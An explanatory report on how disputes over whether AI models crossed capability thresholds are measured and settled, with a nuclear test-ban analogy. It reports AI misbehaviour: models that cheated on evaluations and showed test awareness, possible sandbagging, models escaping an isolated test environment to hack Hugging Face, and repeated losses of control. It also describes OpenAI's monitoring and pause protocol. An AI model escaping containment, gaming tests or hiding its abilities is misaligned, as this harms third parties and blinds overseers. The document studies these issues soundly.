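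Im's simple rule also caught all 11, but it was bound to, because he counted an episode among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the answer key did not expect, which is what the rule looks for. A better measure is the 53 episodes in which the human markers thought the agent had made the wrong decision about a change. The rule caught 24 of these and the benchmark's scoring caught 40, because the rule can't detect a change that was needed but had the wrong content.

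On policy compliance, a trivial rule that declares every episode compliant matched the human verdicts 68.8% of the time, while the four methods matched them between 59.5% and 67.2% of the time. The margins of error are too wide to rank them, but there is no sign that any method could detect violations better than someone who hadn't looked at the episodes. The two human markers agreed on only 65% of episodes at first, and on 74% after deciding to count only the final outcome. One marker was Im and the other was a colleague from the same organisation, so outsiders might have disagreed with them more.

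The choice of tasks would affect the result even with a perfect judge. Suppose a company promised that its agent would make forbidden changes in fewer than 5% of conversations. Without extra safeguards, Im's agents made such changes in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail episodes, by the simple rule's count. The same agents would therefore break the promise if tested on the airline tasks and keep it if tested on the retail tasks.

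### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model breaks into a well-defended test network without help, no later test can show that it lacked the ability, unless it found the answer key or remembered the solution, which would show a different ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, the test harness may have discarded the model's reasoning, or the model's safeguards may have made it refuse the task.

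Evaluations may also disagree because one tester had less time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with Astra before its release. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A tester with 20 days could find a prompt or a tool that brings out a skill that a tester with four days missed. Neither tester would have made a mistake, but the higher score would be the better guide to what the model can do.

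Extra time may not solve the problem of test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. METR observed substantial test awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment. Sol's cheating suggests that it was trying to score well, and its awareness doesn't show that it held back. But if a model deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous skills, its score would look the same as that of a model without those skills.

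METR has a similar worry about conduct. It found Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was overt and OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. This concern makes sense, but it means a cleaner result can't count as evidence of safety unless testers can observe the model in some other way, such as by monitoring its use inside the company.

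### Deciding beforehand what a score would mean

STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, addresses part of this problem by asking developers to state which ranges of scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and whether they set those ranges before or after running the test. In the standard's example, science students without specialist training score 60% on a multiple-choice test about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Answering such questions is easier than doing the experiments, so a model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert-level skill. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence of that skill and calls for further testing.

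Failing an easy test helps rule a capability out, and passing a hard, realistic test helps rule it in. A developer that runs only hard tests will learn little when a model fails, because the model can still be dangerous.

Even on an easy test, a low score can't rule out a capability unless the testers tried hard enough to draw it out. In another of the standard's illustrations, an invented model scores 47.3% under ordinary conditions, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% when the testers also give it more computing time and take the best of five answers. If the limit is 60%, the first two results would rule out the capability and the third would not. Under the standard, testers should therefore also report the prompts, tools, attempts and resource limits they used, and any safeguards that were active.

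For full marks, a developer must also say whether it registered its interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In the example, a developer tells government institutes in Britain and the United States that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model improves novices' results by 30 percentage points or more. A developer may change its interpretation later but should say so openly.

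STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could set a rule-out range far too high, explain it clearly and get full marks. Readers could at least see what was wrong with the range.

### What is the score supposed to measure?

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should state their theory of capability, which is their account of how a model's abilities produce its answers. They treat a score as evidence from which someone infers an ability, so two people with different theories can draw different conclusions from the same results.

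Most benchmarks report an average, which assumes that every question is equally informative. Item response theory, which many school and university tests use, accounts for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones, so two models with the same average can receive different ability estimates. Other theories divide capability into separate skills and specify whether a task needs all of them or just one.

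This matters a lot for dangerous capabilities. Suppose an attack requires three skills, and a test has the same number of questions on each. One model answers every question correctly on two skills and none on the third. Another answers two-thirds of the questions correctly on each skill. Both score 67%, but the first can't carry out the attack. The second could complete it about 30% of the time if its chance of success at each step is two-thirds and the steps are independent. OpenAI's verbal threshold for "end-to-end" cyberattacks implies that a model needs every skill, so an average across separate exercises is a poor way to tell whether a model meets the threshold.

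Jo and Wilson also give a formula for why AI scores vary more than ordinary statistics suggest. In simplified form, the result on question *i* is:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's underlying ability on that question, and εᵢ is random error. The terms between them are shifts caused by the question's wording (xᵢ), the model's settings (h) and its context (c), such as its initial instructions. Repeating the test under the same conditions averages out only the random error. Averaging out the effect of wording would take several versions of each question, but benchmarks usually contain only one.

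Testers would record and justify their theoretical assumptions on a proposed Evaluation Card. The proposal leaves open which theory is correct. Two testers could fill in their cards honestly, choose different theories and still disagree about the model, although they would know why.

### What the parties can settle in advance

A framework can specify the harness, the number of attempts, the reasoning setting, the treatment of cheating, and the exact judge model and prompt. If a threshold had specified all of these, Astra would have had one official score and Sol one official estimate. Other testers could still have published different figures, but those would not have decided whether the model had crossed the threshold. Stating a theory of capability would also settle whether a good average is enough or the model has to show every skill.

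Some disputes would remain because nobody can foresee them. A framework can define cheating, but a new model may find a trick that the definition doesn't clearly cover, and someone will have to classify it. The parties also can't list faults in the test questions beforehand. They can agree on who may remove faulty questions, and require that person to decide without knowing which models passed, but removing a question after the test may still change the verdict.

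Naming a judge makes its verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct, so someone has to check a sample against human markers. Im's results on policy compliance suggest that even this check may not provide a firm standard for some questions. Specifying a harness also limits elicitation to the methods testers knew about when they wrote the specification. If an outsider later uses a better harness to get the model to complete a dangerous task, the official score will still be below the threshold, but it will no longer be a good reason to think the model is safe.

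A detailed public specification could worsen test awareness, because it may end up in the training data of later models and help them recognise the test. Even if the questions stay secret, a model could recognise the harness or the style of the tasks.

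## How have disputes over whether an AI system crossed a line been resolved?

So far, the companies involved have settled these disputes without an outside ruling. In two disputes in 2026, OpenAI interpreted its own safety policy and acted on that reading. In a third case, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that a panel of experts would decide, but they dropped the arrangement before the panel had anything to decide. A better-specified test harness or scoring rule would not have helped much, because people mostly disagreed about what the written threshold meant.

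### One condition or two?

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High rating calls for several kinds of safeguard, including protection against the model deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without this protection. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the group considered this a breach of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

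OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report for the new model. According to that report, the extra protection is necessary only if a model has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The Midas Project had read the framework as requiring the protection for any model rated High in cyber capability.

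If OpenAI was right, the outcome depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and there was no accepted test for that. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on "proxy evaluations", where the model had not shown it. The company's own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not prove that the new model lacked the ability.

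OpenAI had used a different decision rule for each ability. It counted the model as over the line on hacking because its tests could not rule the skill out, but under the line on autonomy because its tests, which it considered imperfect, had not shown the ability. If OpenAI had applied the more cautious hacking rule to autonomy, it would have had to rule out long-range autonomy before counting the model as under the line. The proxy tests might have ruled it out if they were so easy that any autonomous model would pass them, but the statement that the model "did not demonstrate" autonomy doesn't establish that they were.

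Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought that the framework wasn't ambiguous and that OpenAI should have followed it or updated it before the release. The timing is the hardest part for OpenAI to defend, because its clarification appeared in the report on a model it had already tested. The clarification may well be what the drafters had always meant, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have read its policy the same way if the results had been different. Nor can they tell which trigger a developer would have chosen if its model had succeeded more often. If California sought a fine, OpenAI might argue that it lacked fair notice, as Chrysler did over its seat belts, but the argument would be weaker here because OpenAI wrote the standard itself.

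The Midas Project could not sue OpenAI over the alleged breach because only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The environmental groups in the smoke cases could sue polluters directly. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said in an interview that he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

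By mid-November, California had not announced a finding on the allegation. The state sued OpenAI that month, but mainly over a later event. The title of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. OpenAI's reading stands for now because nobody with authority has ruled on it.

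### Had the models that attacked Hugging Face reached Critical?

The later event took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model in an environment meant to be isolated. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

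If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's framework commits the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several critics who thought OpenAI's models had reached that level. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this attack did not count, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

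The first of the two conditions for Critical is that the model can produce, without human help, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading of the policy covered the attack, but he acknowledged that this phrase was open to dispute. It could mean that an exploit of any severity counts, or that the model must be able to produce exploits at every level, including the most severe, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system's core.

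The stricter reading fits the word "all" better, and it would have made the attack hard to use as proof, because an attack shows only the skills the attacker needed. If the models got into Hugging Face without an exploit of the most severe kind, the attack would not show whether they could write one. The critics also had to show that the models could break into "many" hardened systems, which one attack alone could not establish.

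They had a better argument under the second condition, which covers novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets and doesn't mention severity. Johnston noted that the models had worked independently over a weekend, trying different approaches and combining several unknown flaws. OpenAI could still have disputed whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, or whether the strategy was novel or just a new combination of familiar techniques.

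It is also unclear what counts as "the model", because a threshold for what one model can do may or may not cover what hundreds of copies can do together. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's allegation that about 700 agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and act on their own, took part in the attack.

OpenAI gave a partial answer on 7 August, writing that it had assessed earlier models, including Sol, as High rather than Critical. It did not mention its assessment of the unreleased model that had taken part in the attack, or explain what "all severity levels" meant.

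The attack also revived the February dispute. Johnston argued that a model that had spent days attacking another company clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy as a reason to omit the extra safeguards. The argument is strong for the models in the July attack, but the attack is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was several months older and less capable.

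### What a precautionary designation did

OpenAI's announcement of 7 August was mainly about Astra, which had played no part in the attack. Because the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold.

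OpenAI also paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. These pauses are harder to attribute to the precautionary designation. OpenAI later linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack, which would have given it reason to tighten security even if Astra had scored badly on every test.

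On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model to receive that rating. The evidence included Astra's takeover of a hardened operating system, which is close to the severe kind of exploit Johnston thought the threshold might require. But the designation didn't settle how to read the policy. OpenAI wrote in its summary that Astra could exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This resembles the first condition, but it omits the words "of all severity levels" and could include a model that needs some human help. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI thought Astra had met the omitted requirement or thought the requirement didn't matter.

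OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release in the same announcement in which it rated the model as Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company planned to restrict the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. OpenAI therefore never publicly rated Astra as Critical while considering its safeguards inadequate, the situation in which its promise to halt development would have mattered most.

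That timing is less convenient than it looks, because OpenAI had already accepted much of the burden three and a half weeks earlier, when it still had doubts about the result. Acting early in this way is the main advantage of a precautionary designation. The weakness is that the developer controls both dates, so a less careful company could delay its final assessment until its safeguards were ready and take no precautions in the meantime.

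A developer also decides how much doubt is enough to treat a model as over the line. OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" standard to Astra because of its test results, but kept Sol at High after Sol had taken part in a real attack. Astra had done far better than Sol on the recent browser flaws, which gave OpenAI some basis for treating the models differently, but Sol could be weaker than Astra and still be over the line.

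Another of OpenAI's comparisons measures what the models tend to do rather than what they can do. In a simulation based on the July attack, Sol tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. This is encouraging evidence about Astra's behavior, but it has no bearing on whether Astra is Critical, because a model can have a dangerous skill and not use it.

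As a further precaution, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals in capability evaluations as successes (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 55, refuses 10 and fails 35. It scores 65% under OpenAI's rule, 55% if refusals count as failures, and 61% if the tester discards them. The model falls below a 60% threshold only if refusals count as failures.

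OpenAI's rule makes sense for judging what someone could do with the model after getting around its refusals. Martino Lena also considers it defensible, but she objects that the safety report doesn't distinguish the rule from a purely technical decision, even though the rule reflects a preference for overestimating a model's capability rather than missing a danger.

### Who would have recognised AGI?

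Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI set a commercial threshold. Microsoft was to lose its rights to use OpenAI's technology when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

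OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Press reports in December 2024 described a different test in OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. The announcements that Willison quotes mention the definition but don't state it.

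If the panel had used the charter's wording, it would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at all office work, which takes up 40% of working hours and earns 60% of wages. Office work is most of the work if the panel counts wages, but not if it counts hours. The panel would also have had to choose between average workers and experts as the standard for "humans", and decide how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need. It could have tested the system on sample tasks or waited for companies to use it in real jobs, and the two methods might have given different answers.

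The profit test is a strange way to define intelligence, but a panel could have checked much of it in OpenAI's accounts. The panel would still have had to do some forecasting, because the reported wording referred to the ability to generate profits, not profits already earned.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how much judgments about AGI depend on its definition. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper applies several published approaches to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks.

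| What the definition measures | Is the claim correct? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Replacement of human labour | Unclear without evidence that AI has replaced workers on a large scale |
| Position on Google DeepMind's scale of AI levels | No, the systems are on the first rung, "Emerging AGI" |
| A match for an educated adult across the full range of mental abilities | No, mainly because of weak long-term memory |
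| Efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks | No, the best competition entry solved 24% of puzzles that people find easy |

Some of this evidence is already out of date. Astra has since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series as those puzzles, although its score depended heavily on the harness. A panel that measured learning efficiency would have had to choose a harness first, and it might have answered differently in late 2026 than in 2025. But the panel could not have decided which definition of AGI to use by looking at how much models had improved. OpenAI, which stood to gain from an early finding of AGI, could have argued that a system that does most of an educated adult's job shouldn't fail because of its memory or because it is bad at puzzles. Microsoft could have replied that doing many separate tasks well isn't general intelligence.

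Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can publicly adjudicate such a claim until someone specifies the definition, the comparison group, the range of tasks and the rule for certifying the result. The panel would have met part of the last requirement, because OpenAI could no longer have certified its own success. That improves on the charter, which OpenAI wrote and can revise internally. But even an independent panel would still have needed a rule for whether to count hours or wages.

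Aguilera Briones acknowledges that the paper has limits. One person chose the definitions and scored them, and nobody has tested whether other assessors would reach the same results. The paper is also about what would make a good public standard, whereas a contract only needs to settle matters between the parties. In the West Ham case, an expert's arguable reading of a disputed clause bound the parties because they had referred the question to him. Microsoft and OpenAI could likewise have agreed to accept the panel's answer, even if it was debatable.

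The clause could therefore have produced a verdict, but the dispute probably would not have ended there. The losing company could have argued that the panel had answered the wrong question, for example by counting hours when the contract meant wages. A court would then have had to decide whether the companies had left the choice of measure to the panel. With so much money at stake, a lawsuit would have been likely unless the private definition was much more precise than the charter's.

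This was never settled, because Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Fixed dates are a sensible replacement when the purpose is to divide money, because no expert has to judge whether a date has passed. They would not work for a safety threshold, because a model may become dangerous well before or after any date the parties choose.

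### Who can rule on a threshold now?

By mid-November 2026, no court or regulator had publicly ruled on whether an AI model had crossed a capability threshold, and no auditor had made a binding decision on the question. The European Commission probably has the most direct means of making such a ruling. Since 2 August, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents from a developer. If the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating systemic risks, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 lets it ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

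The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. On complex technical questions, those courts have traditionally looked for a "manifest error of assessment" instead of repeating the Commission's analysis. English courts are similarly reluctant to overturn the decision of an expert appointed under a contract, but the parties to the contract agreed to that appointment, whereas an AI developer cannot choose whether the Commission judges it.

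An official evaluation would not necessarily settle a dispute about a company's own threshold. Martino Lena points out that the Commission's AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions that developers partly wrote. If the Commission had tested Sol after the July attack, it could have measured how well Sol wrote exploits, but it would still have had to interpret "all severity levels". The Commission might find it easier to rule that a developer's assessment was inadequate than that its model had reached Critical.

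Martino Lena proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points where developers make judgement calls, and require them to explain their choice at each one. The Office could then compare companies' choices and challenge unusual ones. Under this proposal, OpenAI might have had to explain its reading of the High safeguards in a form that regulators could check against its later conduct. The proposal would not require any particular reading, and it would work best if developers recorded their choices before seeing the test results.

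State attorneys general can investigate and sue companies. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had mostly given investigators public information and redacted messages. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

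In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesman said the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. It could be much larger if the court also counted each misleading statement, or each person who received one. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter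 more to the company than the penalty.

The court could decide the case without ruling on a capability threshold. It has to determine whether OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and whether its testing created a public nuisance, and both could be true even if the model was below the Critical threshold. The thresholds could still come up, because the state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and tested models it knew to be dangerous. A High or precautionary designation would help the state prove what OpenAI knew, which gives developers an unfortunate reason to avoid making one.

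Other authorities are asking similar questions. On 4 August the Iowa Department of Justice (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of a group of states, criticising the company for not confirming that its test environment was isolated. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the group includes 15 states and that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating several AI companies. Alabama has opened its own investigation, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The states' inquiries arose from OpenAI's failure to contain its models, and the states can examine that failure without deciding how capable the models are.

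Auditors and other outside evaluators can directly assess whether a system has reached a capability threshold, but a developer doesn't have to accept their answer unless a law or contract says so. METR came close to giving an outside ruling in June, when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, but its opinion was not binding under that arrangement.

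Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, then committed a few days later to having outside evaluators work inside the company. A developer could go further and agree in advance to accept an evaluator's finding, as oil traders do with an inspector's certificate. Before signing such an agreement, the evaluator should ask what the terms "many" and "all severity levels" mean.

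## Can rivals agree on one measurement for a shared limit?

Rivals have agreed on how to measure a shared limit at least once. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit the size of their underground nuclear weapon tests, but they did not agree on how to measure them until 1990. In the years between, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, largely because the two countries' test sites sit on different rock. AI developers began to discuss a shared limit of their own in late 2026. OpenAI has suggested what to measure, but nobody has yet proposed a number for the limit or a way to check it.

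### One magnitude, two yields

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. Each country was to monitor the other from a distance, in practice with seismometers.

Seismologists work out a yield in two steps. They first calculate a magnitude, m, from the size of the earliest waves to arrive through the Earth. They then convert it to a yield, Y, with a curve fitted to earlier explosions whose yields they know:

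m = a + b × log₁₀ Y

American scientists knew the yields of their own tests, most of which took place in Nevada, so that was where they had a good curve. But the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the energy in these waves. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is older and colder and lets more of it through. The American seismologist John Murphy published curves for both sites:

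Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y

Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

Suppose a Soviet test registers a magnitude of 6.0. The two curves give:

Nevada: log₁₀ Y = (6.0 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 2.57, so Y ≈ 370 kilotons

Kazakhstan: log₁₀ Y = (6.0 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.07, so Y ≈ 117 kilotons

On the Nevada curve, a legal Soviet test looks two and a half times over the limit. American analysts made some correction for the difference in rock, but a number of seismologists thought it was too small. By Murphy's curves, the right correction at the limit is about 0.4 magnitude units. With a correction of 0.2, a test of exactly 150 kilotons would still have looked like about 260 kilotons. Adding seismometers would not have fixed this, because they would all have recorded waves from the same rock.

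The treaty's drafters had foreseen the problem. In a protocol, each side promised to describe the geology of its test sites and reveal the yields of two past explosions in each distinct area, so that the other could calibrate its yield estimates. But the two sides were to exchange the data only after ratification, which the United States put off until 1990, partly because it doubted that it could verify Soviet yields.

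### Slight breaches and likely violations

Because weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly, the two governments also agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. This allowance covered a bomb that turned out bigger than planned, but did not address what should happen if a bomb was within the limit and the other side's estimate was too high.

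In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. It repeated the charge in later years. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment disagreed in 1988, concluding that the pattern of estimated yields was consistent with Soviet compliance with the 150-kiloton limit.

Even a correct curve would have produced some estimates well above the limit for tests that complied. The US government put the uncertainty of its seismic method at about a factor of two. If 95% of estimates fall within a factor of two of the true yield, about one in five tests of exactly 150 kilotons will produce an estimate of 200 or more, so a country that often tests near the limit will soon appear to have broken it.

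The administration wanted a method that it considered accurate to within about 30%, which would reduce those false alarms to about one in 60. In this method, technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface measure how fast the cable shortens. A bigger explosion crushes it faster. Because the method measures the explosion at close range, the rock between Kazakhstan and a distant seismometer doesn't affect the result, but using it required the Soviet Union to let Americans onto its test site.

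In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions, the American one in Nevada in August and the Soviet one near Semipalatinsk in September. Both explosions had planned yields between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Soviet one registered a seismic magnitude slightly above 6, which would correspond to at least 370 kilotons on the curve used to convert magnitude to yield for Nevada tests.

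In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that added the methods to the treaty. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could use the cable method on site and record the explosion at three named seismic stations inside the testing country. Above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to take rock samples. Disagreements went to a joint commission. The protocol took effect that December, but the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so the Americans never used these rights on a Soviet test.

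### Why the two governments could agree

An explosion's yield does not depend on how it is measured, so when the seismic estimate was in doubt, the two sides could compare it with a measurement that worked on a different principle. They could also keep most of their secrets. The host country could block signals that might reveal the bomb's design, and the inspectors had to bring two identical sets of equipment so that their hosts could take one apart.

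The two governments could settle on a round number for the limit by bargaining. They didn't need a scientific justification for it, and nobody claimed that a 151-kiloton bomb was much more dangerous than a 149-kiloton one.

Better instruments were only part of the reason. Mikhail Gorbachev was much more willing than earlier Soviet leaders to admit foreign inspectors, and in 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences had already let an American environmental group set up seismometers near Semipalatinsk. Critics of the Reagan administration suspected it of prolonging the argument about yields to avoid negotiating a complete test ban. If they were right, better seismology would not have satisfied the administration.

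### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and stay within them until they can monitor their models better.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage that it did not see in training and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is:

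log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

N is the number of tokens in the passage, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. These multiply to 0.04, so the log-perplexity is −ln(0.04) ÷ 4, or about 0.80, compared with zero for a perfect predictor.

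The table's third column converts Pachocki's figures into a typical probability, assuming he uses natural logarithms. This is the probability that would produce the same score if the model gave it to every correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
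| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model OpenAI tried on open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| None yet | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities that he can't predict |

A METR staff member, speaking personally, argues that perplexity will remain useful when benchmarks have saturated, because developers have tracked it for years and it keeps falling as models improve. He also prefers it to a limit on training compute because it reflects better training methods as well as bigger computers. The AI newsletter writer thezvi quotes his comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

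The main difficulty with the last column, as Pachocki acknowledges, is that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities. That is defensible, but developers would have to accept the limit without knowing what danger they were avoiding.

### The weaknesses Pachocki lists

Pachocki names four problems with his proposal. Developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their figures are hard to compare. Predicting text isn't useful in itself. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, because all text is partly unpredictable. And perplexity doesn't reflect improvements that come after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

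Because the lowest possible score is unknown, it is hard to say how far apart two limits are. A model whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.7 has removed half of its avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.4.

Perplexity's omission of reasoning is a more serious problem, as OpenAI's own chart illustrates. Thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from reasoning and other later training. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed all of that progress.

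Two models with the same perplexity can differ in ability, just as two explosions with the same magnitude can differ in yield, which was the problem with the Nevada curve. Seismologists could correct for differences in rock once they had measured a Soviet explosion at close range, but AI developers have no independent measurement of intelligence they could use to correct perplexity. Perplexity is more like loss on drying in food testing, where the procedure defines the quantity.

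PYMNTS raises a different objection in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, citing Google DeepMind researchers who say a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. A model could predict 99 tokens of a solution with near certainty, get the one that matters wrong, and still get a very good score. This would be a strong objection to using perplexity to choose a reliable model. It matters less for a limit, because here perplexity may sometimes overstate what a model can do, whereas reasoning makes perplexity understate it.

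### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. It describes perplexity as "our closest approximation of model IQ" and says developers should use it alongside other evaluations. Before passing the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they can monitor their models.

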